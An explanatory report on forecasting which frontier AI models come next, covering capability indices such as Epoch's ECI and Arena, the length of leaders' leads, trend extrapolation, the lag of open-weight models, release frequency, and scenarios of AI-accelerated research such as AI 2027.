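# Forecasting Which AI Models Come Next, How Capable They Will Be and How Widely They Will Be Used

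## What is being forecast when one AI model replaces another

Large language models are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies build the most capable ones, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some way behind. Each company replaces its models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and forecasters try to predict what comes next.

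A prediction about "the next model" can concern any of four things. The release date is the first day people outside the developer can use the model. Capability is how well the model performs on a stated test. The leader is the released model with the highest score on that test on a given date. Share is one model's fraction of total use, measured in messages, revenue or another stated unit.

A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, drew a straight line through the successive leaders on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many tests. Extended to 10 September, the line gave 165.6, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.2 to 171.2. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 9 September, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software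 engineering* gives its score as 166. That makes the line a very good forecast of capability, but it doesn't predict which developer will lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in first place when Epoch drew the line, and a forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would stay ahead would have been right about the score but wrong about the leader, since Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored 164. The line also doesn't predict a release date, because it gives a value for every day in September.

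Which model leads depends on the measure. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, Astra only tied Fable 5.1, though at about 40% of the cost per task.

A model's share of use is even less closely tied to its capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the default for most tasks, although Fable 5.2 was its most capable widely available model. That June, ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI while nobody could use it, because Anthropic had suspended access after a US government directive. A correct forecast of Fable 5's score and rank would not have predicted its share, which was zero for those weeks.

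### Which model counts as the next one

Forecasters need a way to identify which model replaces which. A lineage is a series of models, each built on or replacing an earlier one from the same developer or base model. Some steps in a lineage are easy to identify, such as Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview. Product names don't reliably identify the other steps.

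Two names can refer to the same underlying model, and one name can cover several versions. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying system and differ only in that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Epoch AI scores the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8, so the May version ranks below the March version.

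Model tiers also make it unclear which model replaces which. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, which Epoch rates at 161, 159 and 156. Artificial Analysis treats GPT-5.6 Sol as the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, but by October OpenAI also had a GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same tier name. A forecast of what will replace GPT-5.6 Sol, and when, could therefore defensibly be judged against either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

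Release dates are just as ambiguous. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 13 October. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited number of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Fable 5 has the most complicated record. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports a public release on 9 June, a government restriction on 12 June and a worldwide return on 1 July. Under the definition used here, Fable 5 was released on 9 June and Argon on 30 September, with the limits on access stated alongside. A forecasting contest that counted only lasting public access would use a later date for both.

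Developers also have models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of the model labelled "Model 3" in Anthropic's documents, while staff were already working with a stronger "Model 4". So the frontier, meaning the highest score of any *released* model, is behind what developers have internally. A forecaster who hears that a stronger model exists learns more about future capability than about when that model will be released.

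### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most capability forecasts need a scale that stays usable for years, but a single benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) rarely lasts that long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves little room on either test to show that a successor is better.

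The ECI gets round this by linking many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the index, adapts item response theory from educational testing, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link A and C. With enough overlaps, every model and benchmark can go on one scale.

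Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Because its slope is steeper, ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength well, but over a narrow range, above which they all score near 100%.

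Epoch estimates the three sets of numbers together, from benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use release dates, computing power or the developer's name. If it did, a trend that forecasters found in the index could come partly from the index's own assumptions. The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. In 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version of the fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best guess. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

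The equation does not fix the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because their scores are fixed, those two models have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An index score of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

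Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly, adding a new one can slightly change existing scores, even for models with no new results. By late October, Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. A forecast about the ECI should therefore specify both the model and the date when its score will be checked.

The index also has the faults of the benchmark scores it combines. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers may also train their models towards particular benchmarks, which Epoch is less able to correct for. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate how far those models trail. A single score also hides differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown,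 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering.

### Arena, a ranking from votes

Arena is a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. A visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model similar to the Elo system in chess turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings corresponds to the chance that one's answer beats the other's. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time.

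Arena's equation is the same as Epoch's if a rival model's rating replaces the benchmark's difficulty and the slope is fixed, but the evidence is different. Arena has no answer key. It measures which answers voters prefer to questions they choose themselves, so tone and layout can count alongside correctness, and a model's extra skill at problems that few voters can check may barely affect its rating. An Arena rating may therefore be a better guide to what attracts users, while the ECI may be a better guide to the limit of what a model can do. Epoch leaves such leaderboards out of its index because the fit needs scores between 0 and 1, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

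### How long leaders have lasted

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported how long each model had led the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. No later model has come close to that. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, and the 17 leaders after GPT-4 held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The table lists the six longest leads in Epoch AI's count and the model that ended each.

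| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

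The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of the record, which may both be true. GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared, and competition has since grown fiercer. The last column suggests that frequent updates also shorten leads. Three of these six leads ended because OpenAI replaced its own model, which can happen often at a company that regularly ships small updates, even if no rival catches up. Leads look much longer when counted by developer. On Epoch's September figures, OpenAI held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models, and again from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 with four more. Forecasting which model will lead in three months is therefore far harder than forecasting which company will.

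Epoch acknowledges weaknesses in its count. The count ranks models by their central estimates and treats any increase, however small, as a change of leader. Requiring increases to be statistically significant would moderately lengthen several leads. The count also applies today's scores to past dates, although people at the time saw different ones. It leaves out models from before 2023, for which data are sparse.

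Small differences in score can determine which model counts as the leader, and for how long. In the September figures, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5, so the best-known change of leader in the record depends on 0.3 points. Their 90% intervals are several points wide and overlap almost entirely. A version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch dates to January 2024 scores 126.0. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, GPT-4's time in the lead would have been 317 days instead of 352.

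Fable 5's current lead is similarly fragile. In June, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data behind the July count, GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 161.29 to 161.00, and Epoch listed it as the current leader. By 1 September, Fable 5 led again, by 162.5 to 161.7. A one-point gap also makes little practical difference, adding at most about five percentage points to the expected score on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. Any contest that pays out on a lead this small is close to a coin toss, and the seven-week median may be somewhat unreliable for the same reason.

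### Who leads now

On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the ECI at 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the top since February. Other developers were further behind. On 1 September, when Fable 5 led with 162, Moonshot's best model scored 157, Alibaba's and xAI's 156, and Meta's and DeepSeek's 155.

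The October scores predate Fable 5.2, which passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November to lead the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So Anthropic holds or shares first place on both indices, but OpenAI and Google are close enough that one release could change the order.

Forecasters predict this succession in four ways. Some extend a steady trend, such as Epoch's straight line, and expect the next leading model to fall close to it. Others think a few models arrive well above any such line, and try to predict those jumps. A third group borrows from epidemiology and treats a new model like a new variant of a virus, using early data to estimate how fast it gains share from its competitors. A fourth group looks first at the decisions of companies, which choose what to release, and governments,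 which can hold back a release.

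## The view that successive models follow a steady trend

Forecasters who extend a trend accept that they can't name the company that will release the next leading model. They argue that they don't need to, because several developers are pursuing the same goal, each with more computing power every year and many small improvements to its training methods and data. If one company is late or its model disappoints, a rival usually advances the frontier within weeks. If a model is unusually good, the frontier moves ahead of the trend and the next few releases add little. Over a year or two these surprises largely cancel out, so the frontier's progress can still be predictable.

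The end of 2025 fits this account well. In October, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took first place on the ECI with a score 2.2 points, or about eight weeks' progress, below the straight line Epoch AI later drew through the leading models' scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was half as far below the line in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it in December.

OpenAI released ten of the 13 models on that line, Google two and Anthropic one, so the steady trend could depend on one company rather than on many developers. Without OpenAI's models, the best score in the same data still rises from 144.6 in March 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the rate with them included. But the rise is much less even. The best score stays near 147 from July to November 2025 and then gains six points in one release. Rivals seem able to replace one another over a year, but over a few months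 the steadiness depends a lot on OpenAI's frequent releases.

### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster first selects the models that beat every earlier score when they came out, and leaves out the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, scored 161.1 and 161.6, but Fable 5 already had 162.5, so neither affects the line. Epoch AI also separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the models that preceded them. Its line for reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. An older line runs through ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

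The next step is to fit the line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared distances to the scores. For the reasoning models this gives

expected score = 137.3 + 14.2 × (years since 12 September 2024)

The reasoning line rises by about 0.27 points a week, or 14 points a year, compared with only about 6 points a year for the older line. The 13 record-setters' scores differ from the reasoning line by an average of 0.9 points, or about three weeks' progress, and GPT-5 Pro's differs the most. This close fit is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it looks. Records can only go up, so a rising line will nearly always fit them well, and Epoch already had all 13 scores when it drew the line.

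To forecast, one reads the line's value at a future date, which is about 170 for 1 January 2027. This is the expected score of a new record-setter if one comes out that day. The frontier itself is likely to be slightly lower, because it stays flat between records while the line rises. On 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after Fable 5's release, the frontier was still at 162.5, 2.7 points below the line. Record-setters have arrived about 53 days apart, so a forecast of the frontier on a fixed date should be about a point below the line.

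The last step is the error band, which covers two kinds of uncertainty. The scores themselves are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data and fits a line each time. Models also scatter around any line, so each of the 500 lines gets a bell-shaped spread of likely scores, with a width that depends on how far past models fell from it. Averaging the 500 spreads gives

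chance of a score below x on date t = average of F((x − a − bt) / s)

Here a and b are the starting value and slope of one line, s is the typical distance of models from it, and F is the cumulative Student t distribution, which allows for the small number of models. The 90% band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the result.

The band for 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4. Ten points is more than eight months of progress, so even a fairly tight forecast of scores gives only a loose forecast of when a model will reach a particular score. A model scoring 170 could arrive at any time from August 2026 to about April 2027 and still be inside the band.

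The band is probably a little too narrow. A slope estimated from thirteen models is uncertain, and the usual correction for this would widen the part of the band that comes from scatter by about a quarter by January 2027. More importantly, the band depends on the frontier continuing to follow a straight line. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the data-visualisation group Globaia, which is at the very top of the band for that month. A forecaster would have to refit the line before judging whether the trend has broken, because later updates to the index shifted existing scores.

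### A worked example from GPT-5

A rougher version of the forecast needs only one model and a slope. GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025. Suppose that the frontier rises 15 points a year, a round number close to the fitted rate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 259 days later, on 23 April 2026, so the forecast for that date is

150 + 15 × 259/365 = 160.6

The same calculation for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, gives 162.6. The table compares both forecasts with the scores in the July and September versions of the index.

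| Model | Release | Forecast | July score | September score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 160.6 | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.6 | 161.0 | 162.5 |

In the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.7 points above the forecast, about two weeks ahead of schedule. Fable 5 was 1.6 points below the forecast, more than five weeks behind, and set no record, so the full method would have left it out. By September, after Epoch AI had refitted the index, the error for Fable 5 had shrunk to 0.1 points.

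Drawing a line through one point illustrates the trend but doesn't test it. One point can't determine a slope, so the figure of 15 comes from how fast the frontier rose, including during the months being predicted. GPT-5 is also a lucky starting point, because it sits almost exactly on Epoch's fitted line. Starting from GPT-5 Pro two months later, the same slope gives 158.6 for 23 April, which is 2.7 points too low. A real test would fix the slope in August 2025, using only the data available then.

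### Forecasting followers by their lag

Developers behind the frontier rarely set records, so the line leaves them out. Forecasters usually predict them by lag. They find the date when the leaders first passed the follower's score, count the time since then, and assume that the follower will stay that far behind:

follower's score on date t = frontier's score on date (t − lag)

Most of this work concerns open-weight models. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes as by far the largest open-weight model. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 in Epoch's September data. GPT-5.4 Pro took the frontier past that score on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it was announced. One day earlier, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 152.0. The frontier had passed that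 score in November 2025, nearly eight months before. The lag grows by a day every day until a strong open model shortens it, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

Epoch AI dealt with this by averaging the lag across days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the index. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier estimate covering 2023 to October 2025.

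That 5% rule makes the lag look shorter. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore best read as the low end. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September 2026, so an open-weight model should match it in January 2027 if the lag is four months, or in March if it is six.

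Newer estimates of the lag, mostly for narrower skills, tend to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

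The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's September scores, the same model was 6.9 months behind when it came out.

Open models lag furthest behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may tune open models more heavily to public tests, which would explain the difference, and Epoch's figure may be too low for the same reason. That figure also leaves out models the leading companies haven't released.

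A forecast based on the lag between closed and open models works only if that lag stays roughly constant. The newsletter Interconnects suggests it might persist because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Other forecasters see the lag shrinking and extend that trend to the point where the lag reaches zero. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) uses this method to get the date in its title.

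### Forecasting how often models appear

Trend forecasters also try to predict the pace of releases. They usually count releases, average the days between them and assume that the average will keep falling. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026. If it then halves every year, it will be four days in 2027, two in 2028 and one in 2029. This is the basis for the forecast of "one frontier model a day by 2029". Segreto calls this extrapolation partly a trap.

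Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers a much wider set of models, 223 releases from ten developers since 2018, and gives different numbers. An AI tool generated the report and nobody checked it. The table shows the average number of days between releases in both counts, along with the gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic alone and between models that took first place on the ECI.

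| Releases counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI only (Segreto) | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic only (Segreto) | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Ten developers (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| New ECI leaders (Epoch AI) | – | 61 | 52 | 61 |

The industry's gap between releases is eight days instead of thirty mainly because it pools many companies. Seven developers that each release a model every 56 days together produce one every 8 days. Segreto attributes the industry's acceleration largely to more developers joining in, but the table only partly supports this. Since 2024 the pooled rate has risen 3.6-fold, while OpenAI's own rate has risen about threefold and Anthropic's fourfold, so much of the recent acceleration came from individual companies releasing models more often.

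Extending each company's own record gives much later dates for daily releases. In Segreto's projections, Anthropic reaches daily releases in about 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. The gap between Google's releases widened in 2026, and if that continued, Google would never reach daily releases.

Even those dates assume that the companies can keep speeding up in the same way. Part of the recent speedup came from switching from large, infrequent releases to frequent minor versions, and Segreto points out that a company can make that switch only once. A count of releases also gives a minor version the same weight as a major one such as GPT-4. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, came out in November 2026 with a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon and a cost per task about 17% lower, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

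The trend also depends on the rules for counting releases. Segreto counts models launched together as one release, so the three sizes of GPT-5.6 count once. Segreto's list has no Meta model after April 2025, although Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026. Under Keenable's rules, releases in 2026 are on course to exceed the 2025 total by only 12%. At that growth rate, daily releases would begin in about 2038, nine years later than the headline forecast.

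Models that advance the frontier have hardly become more frequent. Six took first place on the ECI in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first eight months of 2026, with at least two more by the end of November. If the frontier kept rising 14 points a year and a new model came out every day, each would add an average of 0.04 points, far too little to measure with the index.

The time between a company's own releases is the relevant gap for predicting when its next model will come, though it's only a rough guide. Anthropic's seven releases in Epoch's data from February to July 2026 came 28 days apart on average, but the individual gaps ranged from 12 to 58 days.

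### Whether a trend needs a cause

The main objection to all of these forecasts is that they extend a trend without explaining what causes it. Someone who doesn't know why the frontier rises 14 points a year can't know when it will stop rising. Segreto raises a version of this objection, arguing that if gains come mainly from more computing power and data, progress will eventually run into limits on electricity, chips and capital.

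Trend forecasters can reply that the trend combines many causes, and that one can take over as another weakens. Some evidence supports this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that large gains on mathematics and science tests during 2025 had come mostly without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers had more clever techniques still to find, and that progress was more likely to continue than to level off. Estimates of training computation also suggest that no single input determines how capable the leading models are. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, yet it scored three points lower.

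But the arrival of reasoning models is also the best evidence for the objection. When developers changed how they trained models, the best models began improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, notes only that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Extending the older trend line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Fable 5 scored 162.5.

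Forecasters could not have predicted that change from the older line, but they could have detected it fairly quickly by comparing new scores with the line's error band. In December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models came out, o1 scored 142.7, above the band's upper limit of 139.2 at the time.

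## The view that some models arrive as sudden jumps

Trend forecasters could tell within three months that reasoning models had departed from the old trend, but their method could not have predicted the change. Other forecasters think such jumps are the main thing to predict, because one release far above the trend can bring as much progress as several ordinary ones. They ask what causes jumps and how often they happen.

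### What forecasters mean by a step change

The phrase "step change" can mean a jump in level, a change in slope or a jump in lead. A jump in level is a one-off gain, in which a model scores well above the trend for its date but later models improve no faster than before. A change in slope is a lasting rise in the yearly gain, even if the first model after the change scores barely above the old trend. A jump in lead means that one model beats its rivals by enough to stay ahead for some time.

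OpenAI's o1 is a fair candidate on all three counts, because it was well above the older trend line, the frontier then rose more than twice as fast as before, and no other model since GPT-4 has led for as long. GPT-4 qualifies easily on lead, since no model overtook it for almost a year, but not on slope, since the model that did scored barely higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, describes a jump in level without a clear change in slope: Claude Mythos Preview was well above trend on Anthropic's own index in April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old line.

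A forecasting question has to make clear whether it is testing for a jump in the level of capability or a faster rate of progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used a demanding test of rate. It asked forecasters for the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. METR measured progress in "effective compute", the extra computing power that developers would have needed to get the same improvement without better algorithms. A single outstanding model could pass a test of level even if progress remained far below that pace.

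### Why forecasters expect jumps

A new training method can produce gains that developers had not yet pursued. The standard example is OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024. However, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before those models came out. That date is approximate, but reasoning models may not explain all of the speedup.

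Developers also increase model size in big steps. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. Todd argues that an unusually large training run brings forward capabilities that would have come later anyway, and that the developer can't keep increasing its computing power at that rate. If so, progress should slow after the jump until the trend catches up. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how large the run was, and Forecasting AI Futures points out that one guess, 10^27 arithmetic operations, is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training.

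The third cause would make the trend steeper. If AI helps researchers build the next model sooner, and that model helps even more, the wait between releases keeps getting shorter. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which limits the effect. Todd estimates that if researchers became 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

The best evidence for this effect comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in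 *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

That evidence has serious limitations. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limitations that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

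The same record can show either a one-time jump in capability or a change in the rate of progress, depending on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate otherwise. The change in rate is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone forecasting the public frontier therefore can't simply double its rate of progress, because Anthropic's internal gains reach that frontier only when the company releases the models.

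The next few releases usually show which explanation is right. If a model was a fluke or the product of one oversized training run, its successors should move back towards the old trend. If AI is speeding up research, they should rise further above it. Todd also considers a fourth possibility, that models are learning general planning and error-correction skills, which would carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. That would also keep later models above the trend on tests of long tasks, so scores alone might not distinguish it from AI speeding up research.

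### AI 2027, a scenario in which each model hastens the next

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenBrain has trained its public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 operations and is building data centres that could train a model with ten times as many. The company focuses on developing models that are good at AI research.

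Agent-1 eventually doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, the rate at which the company learns to get more capability from the same computing power. Agent-2 triples the original pace. During 2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 raise it to ten times the original, so what used to be a year of progress takes about five weeks. OpenBrain then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

One objection is that researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But if the other half comes from computing power and continues at its old rate, tripling algorithmic progress only doubles total progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and a tenfold speed-up multiplies it by 5.5.

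Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves AI, but his median had already moved to 2028. A year can be the most likely one even when the event will probably come later. Other members of the team had later medians, so the team didn't present 2027 as the date by which they expected all this to have happened. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Eli Lifland, another author, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a concrete scenario gives other people a starting point, because they can say which events they think would or wouldn't happen.

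The authors have since changed their dates several times, in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. By April they were moving their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November update focuses on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

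| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 most likely; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| January 2026 | Autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors think 2027 likely |

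The August update shows how the assumption of accelerating progress turns into a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the part above 1 would double every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to need an uplift of 20. The wait is then

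months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21

which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, and with that figure the date moves to November 2027. Small differences in an uncertain growth rate shift the answer by half a year. The authors also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were ahead of their forecast. METR's figures imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and they think the model was wrong.

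The order of events in *AI 2027* has held up better than its authors' confidence in any one date. Their forecasts have shifted by years in both directions within 19 months, and the latest change depends mostly on one heavily redacted report. They also assume that there will be no substantial, deliberate slowdown in AI development.

### Adding a jump to a numerical forecast

A simpler approach is to count past jumps and assume that they arrive at random at a constant rate. Suppose a forecaster looks back over 3.5 years and counts two, the first reasoning models and Mythos Preview. The chance of at least one more in the next six months is

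1 − e^(−(2 / 3.5) × 0.5) = 25%

A forecaster who thinks Mythos Preview was close to the trend counts only one jump, and the chance falls to 13%, so the estimate depends heavily on how one model is classified. The estimate would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on two jumps, because two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for a count of two includes rates that imply anything from a 3% to a 64% chance.

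Suppose the trend adds 7.5 points in six months and a jump adds another 6, a size chosen for illustration. With a 25% chance of a jump, and ignoring the small chance of two, the average gain is 7.5 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.0 points. This average describes the forecast poorly because the possible gains form two clusters, a large one around 7.5 points if there is no jump and a smaller one around 13.5 if there is. If models scatter by about a point around each value, 9.0 is on the edge of the first cluster and far from the second.

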